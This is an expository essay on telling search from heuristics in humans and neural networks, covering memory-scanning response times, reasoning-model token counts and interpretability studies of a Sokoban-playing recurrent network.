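Baylor University's student manual *Lab 4. Searching Short-Term Memory* still teaches the simple reading of such results, that a rising line means serial processing and a flat line means parallel processing. Townsend (1990) objects in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* that a rising line by itself shows only that capacity is limited. A parallel process that divides a fixed capacity among the items can produce the same line.

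Suppose one comparison takes 38 milliseconds when it uses all the capacity. If *s* comparisons run at once and share the capacity equally, each runs at 1/*s* of full speed, and they all finish after 38*s* milliseconds.

The result also holds if comparison times vary at random. Suppose they follow an *exponential distribution*, in which the chance that a comparison finishes in the next millisecond does not depend on how long it has been running. At full capacity, comparisons finish at a rate of *v* = 1/38 per millisecond. When *k* comparisons are still running, each has a rate of *v*/*k*, so the rate at which one of them finishes is

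*k* · (*v*/*k*) = *v*.

The next comparison therefore finishes after 38 milliseconds on average, however many are running. The remaining comparisons then share the capacity it used. After *s* such steps, the average total is again 38*s* milliseconds. The distribution of total times is also the same as for a serial scan with exponentially distributed comparison times, so recording more trials would not distinguish the parallel process from the serial one.

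| Digits in the list | One at a time | All at once, sharing capacity | All at once, each at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 ms | 38 ms | 38 ms |
| 2 | 76 ms | 76 ms | 57 ms |
| 4 | 152 ms | 152 ms | 79 ms |
| 6 | 228 ms | 228 ms | 93 ms |

The last column shows a parallel process that does not share capacity. It still slows down with longer lists because the person has to wait for the slowest comparison, and the slowest of six tends to be slower than the slowest of two. Its average is 38 · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*s*), which rises less with each added item. Sternberg calculated the steepest rise that parallel comparisons could produce if they did not affect one another, and his students' times rose faster. But his argument does not apply when comparisons slow one another down by sharing capacity.

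The similar slopes for "yes" and "no" responses also do not show whether the comparisons are serial or parallel. They suggest that the mind completes all the comparisons before responding, but a parallel process can do this too.

Townsend points out that response times that stay flat as the list grows are often more informative than ones that rise. A serial process could produce flat times only if each comparison sped up in exact proportion to the length of the list, which is hard to believe. Thornton and Gilden (2007) later studied visual search using trials with several targets. They found that a parallel process with limited capacity better explained many tasks that researchers had presumed to be serial, though some tasks with small displays did seem to be serial.

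### Slowing one comparison at a time

The difficulty arises because researchers who change the number of items also change the share of capacity each item gets. A better method keeps the number fixed and makes individual comparisons harder. Sternberg introduced an early form of this method in 1969, and James Townsend and Georgie Nozawa extended it to whole distributions of response times in 1995.

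Take a list of two items. At full capacity, an easy comparison needs 40 milliseconds and a hard one 60. The researcher makes neither comparison hard, only the first, only the second, or both. The interaction between the two changes is

*T*(both hard) − *T*(first hard) − *T*(second hard) + *T*(both easy),

where *T* is the average response time. The table leaves out the time for seeing and moving, which cancels in this sum.

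| Hard comparisons | Serial | Parallel, each keeps half the capacity | Parallel, freed capacity passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80 ms | 80 ms | 80 ms |
| First only | 100 ms | 120 ms | 100 ms |
| Second only | 100 ms | 120 ms | 100 ms |
| Both | 120 ms | 120 ms | 120 ms |
| Interaction | 0 ms | −40 ms | 0 ms |

In the serial process, each hard comparison adds 20 milliseconds whether or not the other is hard. In the parallel process with fixed shares, making the second comparison hard adds no time if the first is already hard, because the person already has to wait for the first to finish.

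Townsend and Nozawa's method goes beyond averages by replacing each *T* in the sum with *S*(*t*), the proportion of trials on which the person has not yet responded at time *t*. In the serial example, only the trials with two easy comparisons have ended after 90 milliseconds, so the sum is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. After 110 milliseconds, only the trials with two hard comparisons are still running, so the sum is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. In the parallel example with fixed shares, the sum is −1 from 80 to 120 milliseconds and never positive. Real response times vary, which smooths these steps into curves but keeps their signs. A serial scan of both items gives a curve that is first negative and then positive, while a parallel scan gives one that is negative throughout. These predictions hold for any distribution of comparison times.

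Researchers in Belgrade applied the method to a version of Sternberg's task, testing five people on more than 5,000 trials each. The participants memorized two invented words, such as MAL and NAM, and judged whether a third word matched either. The researchers made a comparison harder by choosing words that sounded alike, and analysed the trials without a match. One person appeared to scan serially throughout, and another appeared to scan in parallel throughout. The other three appeared to scan serially when the test word came 0.7 seconds after the list, and in parallel when it came after two seconds. If the researchers had averaged the five people's results, they would have concluded that everyone scanned serially. Five people are too few to show how common each pattern is, but their results make it doubtful that human memory is always scanned the same way.

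The factorial method assumes that making one comparison harder doesn't change the speed of the other. The process in the last column of the table violates this assumption, because a harder first comparison delays the moment when the second gets extra capacity. This process produces an interaction of zero, as a serial scan does. The method can therefore distinguish serial processing from parallel processing with fixed shares of capacity, but not from every kind of parallel processing.

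Whether a system works serially or in parallel is also separate from whether it searches or applies heuristics. A computer with enough processors could score all 300 of a robot planner's candidate sequences at once, and a library of heuristics could check its rules one at a time. The planner's response time would then stay the same as candidates were added, while the library's would rise with each new rule.

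### Networks that always take the same time

Many neural networks, such as the chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained, run every input through the same layers once, so their latency is constant by design. Constant latency would be informative in a person, who could take longer on some problems, but in these networks it reflects only the number of layers the designers chose.

For such systems, researchers need a quantity that can vary. They can control the number of computing steps and record how the answers change. Wang and colleagues did this by varying KataGo's visits per move, and others have given a network that plays Sokoban extra steps before it moves. Researchers can also let the system set the number of steps and measure it, which is possible with *reasoning models*. These language models write out a *chain of thought* before giving an answer, usually after training that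 rewarded correct answers. They write in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Each token takes another pass through the network, so the number of tokens is a count of computing steps. Researchers prefer this count to seconds, which depend on the hardware.

### Token counts and human response times

De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, tested whether reasoning models generate more tokens on problems that take people longer. They gave people and models the same problems and compared people's response times with the models' token counts. The final study covered seven kinds of problem, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, while the coloured-grid puzzles of the ARC challenge took the most of both.

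*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that, for DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between tokens and response times was 0.97 across the seven kinds of problem and averaged 0.57 within each kind. The first figure is high but rests on only seven points. The second is a stricter test because it compares problems of the same kind, and it leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained.

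Problem length could produce part of such a match, because a longer problem takes people longer to read and may also give a model more to write about. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that length correlated with human response time at 0.669, so the researchers removed the part of the human and model measures that length could predict. The remaining correlation was still highly significant for the model GPT-OSS-120B.

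The match does not extend to every task. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) gave people and models 50 items with invented words. One model, o4-mini, wrote more tokens for items that took people longer, but across the reasoning models and prompts, the researchers found no general correspondence between token counts and human processing demands.

Even where the totals match, people and models can spend their time differently. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared right and wrong answers to the same problem. Models wrote more tokens when they got the problem wrong, while people spent less time. Both take longer on harder problems, so comparing averages for each problem would miss this difference. The difference suggests that people tend to give up on problems they can't solve, while models tend to keep writing.

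Other critics doubt that the correlation is evidence about mechanism. Hu and Wang summarize three objections from 2026. Vankov and colleagues found that changing a model's "reasoning effort" setting hardly affected accuracy in five of six tasks, and that models wrote at length about problems as easy as 2 + 2. They suspected that models had learned to be wordy. Yueqing Hu argued that the text may help a model produce its answer without describing the computation behind it. Dujmović likened the inference to comparing a bird with a car, since two systems can behave alike but work by different means. De Varda and colleagues replied that they claim people and models allocate effort similarly, not that they use the same algorithm. On that reading, their results are not evidence about whether people or models search.

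Hu and Wang then ran two versions of GPT-OSS on six of the seven kinds of problem at low, medium and high effort. The match with human times hardly changed, with correlations across tasks of 0.893, 0.887 and 0.892. But this was a weak test, because the effort setting barely changed how much the models wrote, especially about arithmetic. Hu and Wang think the setting puts an upper limit on how much a model writes, and that training has already fixed the amount it writes about each problem.

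The arithmetic results are evidence against the idea that the models were simply wordy. In 47 of 48 comparisons, models wrote more about the harder type of sum, such as one with three numbers instead of two. People took reliably longer over sums with a carry when the sums were in digits, but not when they were in words. The larger model's token counts showed the same pattern, which a general habit of writing too much would not produce.

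A learned heuristic for how much to write could still make token counts follow difficulty, whether or not the model compared any alternatives. Training might teach a model to write at length whenever a problem has features that usually make problems hard, such as a carry or a third number. Some evidence suggests that the match between token counts and human times depends on this kind of training. Smaller models trained to imitate the reasoning of larger ones kept the long, step-by-step form, but their average correlation with human times was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated.

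### When harder puzzles get less reasoning

Models do not always produce more tokens on harder problems. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models from early 2025 on four puzzles whose size they could control. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so three disks need seven moves and ten need 1,023.

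As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote more but solved fewer of them. Near the size at which they stopped solving any, they began to write less, though they usually had much of their token budget left. This drop in length was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues took it as a sign of a fundamental limit on how these models scale their reasoning.

Other results look smoother. *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several cognitive skills, found that token use rose roughly exponentially with item difficulty. But its figures are averages over many models, which could hide a drop in some of them, and they include the tokens in the question, so longer questions also raise the count.

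*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose author credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, disputes the conclusion about a fundamental limit. It argues that the test did not separate reasoning from typing out long answers, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. The first objection is a reasonable one for the largest puzzles. If each move takes five tokens to write, the solution for 14 disks needs about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Shojaee and colleagues allowed. A model that stops early on such a puzzle may be responding sensibly to a limit that makes a full answer impossible.

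But eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 1,300 tokens at the same rate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already failing at that size. It also failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Output limits and impossible puzzles cannot explain those failures.

The third objection is the most useful for interpreting latency, and Shojaee and colleagues partly share it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but about four in the river crossing. They suggest that larger versions of the river-crossing puzzle are rare on the web, so the model may have seen few in training. They also warn that a problem's difficulty for a model may depend more on what the model has learned than on how much computation the problem needs. A researcher who plots tokens against the number of moves is therefore assuming that problems that need more computation are also harder for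 the model.

The drop in tokens is weak evidence about whether the models search. A person who works through alternatives on a small puzzle may glance at a huge one and give up, and Han-yu Wang's results suggest that people do this often. A model that follows a memorized procedure could also stop when the procedure becomes too long. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models failed at about the same puzzle size as they did without it, so finding the method was probably not the main obstacle. The models may have had trouble carrying out many steps without a mistake, which would affect both a system that searches and one that follows rules.

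### What a token count leaves out

Token counts seem to measure something about the computation a problem needs. *Think Fast* (2026) compared the number of tokens reasoning models used on questions with accuracy on the same questions without written reasoning. For o3-mini, the rank correlation was about −0.7, so questions that took more tokens were usually harder to answer without written reasoning. The measure is coarse because o3-mini's counts come in multiples of 64.

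The number of tokens a model writes before answering does not show what it used them for. Suppose two models each write 200 tokens before choosing a move in a puzzle. One uses 20 tokens on each of ten possible moves, predicting where each leads, and takes the best. The other recites a learned procedure with 20 steps of ten tokens each. Only the first model searches, but both have the same latency.

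Reading the text may not solve this. The first model's text would mention ten moves, but the words may not match the computation. De Varda points out in the MIT News account that models' reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and he thinks the real computation probably takes place in the network's internal activity and not in language. A model could settle on a move during its first pass and then write about alternatives that never affect its choice. It could also compare several moves within a single pass and write down only the one it chose.

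Researchers can test whether the words in a model's written reasoning matter by changing them, much as ablation tests whether part of a network's activity matters. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) made a small reasoning model less likely to write words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". Its responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter with little loss of accuracy, even though a reader would take "alternatively" as a sign of search. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study in which removing half of the written reasoning hardly affected performance. These results show that some of the text is unnecessary for the answer, but not that all of it is. A model that rarely writes "alternatively" may still compare alternatives in other words.

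Developers can also train models to produce a particular pattern of lengths. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes how Zhang and colleagues trained models so that the reasoning for a combined problem would be about as long as the reasoning for its parts added together. In one small model, deviations from the researchers' standard for reasoning effort fell by 40.5%. Accuracy also rose, so the training changed more than the length. But an investigator who saw only the finished model could not use the additive lengths as evidence of how it solves problems, the way Sternberg used additive times in people, because the researchers had trained the model to produce those lengths.

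Additive lengths would be hard to interpret even without such training. A model writes its tokens one after another, so the lengths for two parts of a problem will add up whenever the model writes about them separately. Any parallel computation happens within each forward pass, and the token count doesn't measure it. A more informative experiment would stop the model at different points in its reasoning, ask for its best move each time, and change one fact about where a move leads. If the model searches in its text, its choice should respond to the change once it has written out the consequences of that move, and should respond less if the researchers delete that passage. If the choice responds just as well without the passage, the relevant computation happens elsewhere, and researchers would have to look for it in the network's activity.

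## A Sokoban network: extra thinking time and plans read from the inside

The text that a language model writes before answering may have little to do with how it reaches the answer. Researchers avoid this problem by studying a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban and writes no text. They can give it extra computing steps and see what changes, and they have worked out a good part of what happens inside it during those steps.

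### A puzzle with pushes that no one can take back

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets on a 10-by-10 grid, including the outer wall.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network to play Sokoban from rewards alone. Here "model-free" describes a training method that supplies neither a world model nor a planning procedure, which leaves open what the network learns. In the ring of rooms, the word described an agent that relies on stored values. The Sokoban network is convolutional, like KataGo's, so information passes mainly between neighbouring squares. It is also *recurrent*, meaning it carries its internal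 activity over from one move to the next. Before each move, it runs through its three layers three times.

After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. Three networks whose designers had built in the structure of a planning method solved between 56% and 84%.

Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to handle new situations, learn from little data and solve more problems when given more time to think. Their network did all of this. They also asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly.

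It is fair to ask whether the network's behavior counts as "planning", but the paper's criteria cannot distinguish search from a library of heuristics. The chess networks also handled new positions well, and that did not show whether they searched. Extra time can also help a system that doesn't compare alternatives. If information crosses the board a few squares at a time, a rule that depends on distant squares needs several steps to take effect.

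### Walking in circles before the first push

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network. They gave it extra time by showing it the opening position repeatedly without carrying out the moves it chose. Six of these "thinking steps" raised its success rate by 4.7%, and the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps.

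The extra steps mostly prevented hasty pushes. On levels that the network solved only with six thinking steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four moves too early when it didn't have them. In one such level, it blocked the way for a second box while moving the first. The network needed no further training to solve these levels with the extra steps, but someone who saw only its failures would call it greedy and might conclude that it follows a rule such as "push the nearest box onto the nearest target".

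The network often takes extra time on its own by walking in a small loop and returning to where it started without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this "pacing". Every move lowers the score by 0.1 points, so an observer would naturally count the loop as a mistake. It looks like dithering or a stuck routine, much as the wasp's repeated visits to her burrow did. A workshop version of the study, *Planning Behavior in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban*, calls such moves "redundant actions".

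Several experiments suggest that most of these loops are useful because they give the network time to compute:

- Of the 13,702 loops that the researchers recorded, most began within the first five moves of a level. Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops.
- When the network was about to walk a loop, the researchers gave it the same number of thinking steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, it then made the same moves as before for at least 30 moves.
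- The researchers retrained the network with the option of standing still. When they made standing still cheaper than walking, the network stood still more and walked in loops less, while the total number of idle moves stayed roughly the same.

The scoring helps explain why training would produce this behavior. Six wasted moves reduce the score by 0.6 points, while a hasty push that makes the level unsolvable loses the 10 points for solving it.

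*Pacing Outside the Box*, the researchers' blog post on the work, calls this a "black-box" investigation, meaning they did not need to look inside the network. They did need to change its conditions. A record of the loops would not have been enough, because the network also walks in circles after making a level unsolvable, continuing until time runs out and achieving nothing.

Pacing is still not evidence of search, because a learned habit of waiting whenever a level looks hard would produce the same pauses. A similar habit could make a language model's answers longer. The experiments show that the network uses the time, but they don't show what it computes.

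### Arrows on the board

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on another copy of the network. For each square of the board, the probes had to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Each probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stores for that square. Other probes, which received the board instead of the network's activity, did much worse, so the network had computed information about its future moves that these probes could not read from the board.

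The predictions, drawn on the board as arrows, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. In one level, Bush and colleagues saw the network mark a short but impossible route for a box, then replace it with a longer one. When the researchers held the player still for five moves, the arrows matched its later moves better and better.

Taufeeque and colleagues used similar probes to study the loops. They measured accuracy with the *F1 score*, which is high only if most of the predicted pushes happen and the probe predicts most of the pushes that do happen. On hard levels, the score was 51% at the start of a loop and 68% at the same point in levels without a loop. It then rose by 0.96 points per move during loops and by 0.60 otherwise. So the network tends to loop when its plan is poor, and the plan improves faster during loops. However, the two sets of results overlap, and some loops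 are probably accidents.

Bush and colleagues then edited the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long route, where the network normally takes the short one. At each move, they changed the activity on squares along the short route so that the probe would read "never", and they added an arrow at the start of the long route. Editing the third layer made the network solve the level by the long route 98.8% of the time when the player had to walk one of the routes, and 80.6% of the time when it had to push a box along one. Edits of the same size in random directions succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time.

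These edits show that the plan affects what the network does, but not how the network arrived at it. A library of heuristics could also record its intended moves in advance. Bush and colleagues give examples in which the network adapts its plan as walls appear and disappear. This resembles shutting the door in the ring of rooms, but is a weaker test. The new wall appears in the network's next input image, so a library with rules about walls could respond just as quickly.

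A readable plan does not depend on pacing either. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a network without memory, which starts afresh at every move and so cannot use idle moves to think. A probe could still read its pushes up to 50 moves ahead with about 80% accuracy.

The two teams read very similar plans from inside the network but disagreed about whether search produced them. Bush and colleagues thought the process closely resembled a search that works from the boxes and the targets at the same time. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They found no sign that it held two plans at once, and no probe could read a separate value for each plan. The number of thinking steps a level needed was only weakly related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. This last result shows only that the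 network doesn't work like A*.

### How a route grows

To resolve the question, some of the same researchers examined the network's weights. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could now read the plan without probes. The network's three layers have 32 *channels* each, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. In 59 of these 96 channels, which the researchers call *path channels*, the numbers mark future moves. For example, a high number on a square in a "box right" channel means that the network will push a box right from that square.

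The researchers tested this by erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier moves, while letting the network recompute those channels from the current image. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the path channels matter more even when the number of channels is equal.

Some path channels store moves that are still far off. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second push until the first box has passed.

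The network extends its plan with *kernels*, small grids of weights through which the numbers on one square affect the numbers on neighbouring squares. Pushing a box right moves it one square right, and the "box right" kernels extend the route to that square. They therefore contain part of a world model, which the network learned without being given one. Other kernels extend routes backwards from the targets or let them turn a corner.

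Obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop a route from running through a wall. If two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains, a mechanism the researchers call *winner-takes-all*.

One level, on a board of 20 by 20 squares, shows how these parts work together:

1. The network marks the first squares of a route away from the box and the last squares of a route into the target. Both ends then grow.
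2. The route from the target reaches a junction, where it can go straight on or turn. The kernels for going straight are stronger, so that option suppresses the turn.
3. The straight route meets a wall, turns and runs into another wall.
4. The second wall produces a negative number. The kernels that extended the route now carry this number back along it, and the route weakens as far as the junction.
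5. The turn at the junction is no longer suppressed. The route grows that way until it meets the route from the box, and the plan is complete.

To check the fourth step, the researchers changed the negative numbers near the second wall to positive ones. The network then kept the bad route and planned to push the box through the wall. They repeated the test at points in 512 levels where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative number. Making that number positive preserved the neighbouring part of the plan in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative numbers in the short-term channels, including winner-takes-all.

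### Does the network compare routes?

A system that grows one route and repairs it when it hits a wall would be looking ahead but not searching. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore built a level with two equally good routes from the box to the target, and found the evidence of competing plans that was missing in 2024. Both routes appeared in the path channels at the start, but one was slightly stronger and suppressed the other within two moves. When the researchers removed the kernels that connect the two directions, both routes stayed active.

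The network chooses the stronger route rather than adding up the penalties for each route's moves, although training penalized every move. A short route usually wins because its two ends meet sooner. To separate the effect of length from that of speed, the researchers started the network with two partly finished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one.

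The network's activity contained both routes, and the network chose the longer one because it compared them by a poor measure. The mistake came from the evaluation, as KataGo's did with circular groups. Someone who saw only the moves might think that the network had not considered the shorter route.

On balance, the network searches, in the sense defined here. It generates several routes, predicts where pushes lead, and chooses between the routes by how strongly they connect a box to a target. But it compares routes while it is still building them instead of scoring each finished plan separately, which would explain why the earlier probes found no value for each plan. Each kernel on its own is also a simple rule, like the text replacements in Carlini's chess engine.

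Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues. This claim is less certain because it also requires the network to represent an objective internally, and the strength of a route is only a rough substitute for an explicit objective.

### A plan that fades on a large board

The network learned on 10-by-10 boards, and its output layer fits only that size. To test it on larger boards, the researchers replaced the output layer with a small probe that reads the next move from the network's activity. The probe predicts the original network's move correctly 77.9% of the time.

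With this change, the network solved the level with the dead end at 20 by 20 squares but failed at 30 by 30 and 40 by 40. It also solved a simple level, in which the player pushes boxes along a zigzag corridor, at sizes up to 15 by 15, but failed from 16 by 16 onwards, however many thinking steps it received.

These results look like a typical case of heuristics failing outside the range where they work. The network succeeds near the conditions it was trained on, then fails abruptly when the board grows by one row and one column. The larger zigzag levels contain no new kind of obstacle and require no clever choice, so a system that searches should apparently be able to solve them. Extra thinking time doesn't help either, which would strengthen the impression that the network isn't searching.

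The path channels suggest a different explanation. On the 40 by 40 board, the network begins to build a route as usual, but the numbers get weaker with distance and the route dies out after 10 to 15 squares. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each square passes on 85% of its strength to the next, and the network ignores anything below 10% of full strength. After *n* squares, the strength is

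0.85^*n*,

which is 10.3% at 14 squares and 8.7% at 15. The route therefore stops after 14 squares. More time would not help, because the route has already stopped growing.

If this explanation is right, stronger kernels should extend the route. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2, without further training. The network then solved the dead-end level at sizes up to 40 by 40 squares and the zigzag level at sizes up to 25 by 25. In the simplified calculation, each square would now pass on 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02 times its strength, so the route would no longer fade.

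A larger factor can do harm. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but the detailed account reports success with 1.2 and shows that at 1.4 the plan on the 40 by 40 board gets stuck in a loop. In the simplified calculation, 1.4 would make every route, including dead ends, grow by 19% per square. The real network limits how large its numbers can get, but the calculation suggests why wrong routes would become harder to remove.

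The repair is good evidence for the explanation, because if the network had lacked the rules for large boards, increasing its existing weights uniformly would be unlikely to supply them. The evidence has limits, though. The researchers also tried other changes, such as multiplying all the weights or only those of the path channels, which worked less well. They report the repair on two kinds of level they designed themselves, not on a large set of puzzles.

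The observer who suspected that the network was applying rules outside their training range would have been partly right, because training on small boards made the kernels only as strong as small boards require. But the observer would have been wrong to conclude that the network does not plan or does not represent where a push leads. This network never completed the plan, whereas Leela's network sometimes found the right move and then overrode it.

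### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

All of this relies on internal evidence to settle what errors cannot, but internal evidence can also fit more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested how serious this problem is, using networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations and check each one.

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes *XOR*, a function of two inputs that is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. One way to build XOR from simpler logical steps is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and accept either. Both methods always give the same answers, but their intermediate steps differ. The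 researchers asked which steps the network used and where in the network they occurred.

They tried the two approaches researchers commonly use. One starts with the network. They ran every possible part of it on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logical steps that fit the neurons' activity, and found 535.8 on average, or 45,543 in all.

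The other approach starts with an algorithm. Researchers took two algorithms for computing XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could correspond to the steps of each. To test a match, they changed the result of a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked that both gave the same output. In total, 159 matches passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

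The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and their neurons, and none had exactly one interpretation of its circuits. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

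Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that an explanation need not be unique if it lets researchers predict and control what a network does. Another is to set stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all the network's internal states, or requiring evidence that the parts it leaves out have no effect. Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because several may be about equally simple. They also suggest combining different kinds of evidence. They acknowledge that their networks are very unlike large language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger networks should show why.

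### Which explanations survive for Sokoban

The account of the Sokoban network does not meet the strictest criteria. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and erasing the memory of the channels outside the plan did some harm, so the account explains only part of what the network does.

The Sokoban study does better at predicting new interventions. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from small random variations, so Méloux and colleagues had no unfamiliar cases where rival explanations might predict different behaviour. Sokoban has an enormous number of boards, including sizes that the network never saw in training. The researchers used their knowledge of the path channels to make the network plan through a wall, choose a longer route and solve a 40-by-40 board.

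Intervening is not enough, since all 159 matches in the XOR network had passed an intervention test. An intervention helps only if the rival explanations predict different results. Removing the kernels between two competing directions is therefore more informative than editing the arrows on a route. If the network had built only one route at a time, there would have been no second route to survive the change.

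The number of explanations also matters less for a broad question than for a detailed one. Many of the 45,543 explanations of the XOR network differ only in which neuron performs which step. Two accounts of the Sokoban network could differ in the role they give a particular channel, yet both include the network building competing routes and choosing one. A rival account would cast doubt on whether the network searches at all only if it explained the competing routes, the dead end and the repair without any comparison between routes. None of these studies proposes such an account, but that does not show that none exists.

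Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and kernels in four more copies of the network trained from different random starts, so the original result is unlikely to be peculiar to one network. But they found the channels with an automatic method designed to look for these types, so the result doesn't rule out other mechanisms alongside them. They also warn that other kinds of network may learn to play Sokoban differently.

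Some of the network's odd choices remain unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, switches to another and then returns to the first. This can save walking, but the researchers don't know what determines when it switches. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can also make the network adopt a different plan that isn't the best one. From outside, this sensitivity looks like a sign of brittle heuristics, and it could come from heuristics that the researchers haven't found. It could also come from two routes of nearly equal strength, where a tiny change determines which one the network follows.
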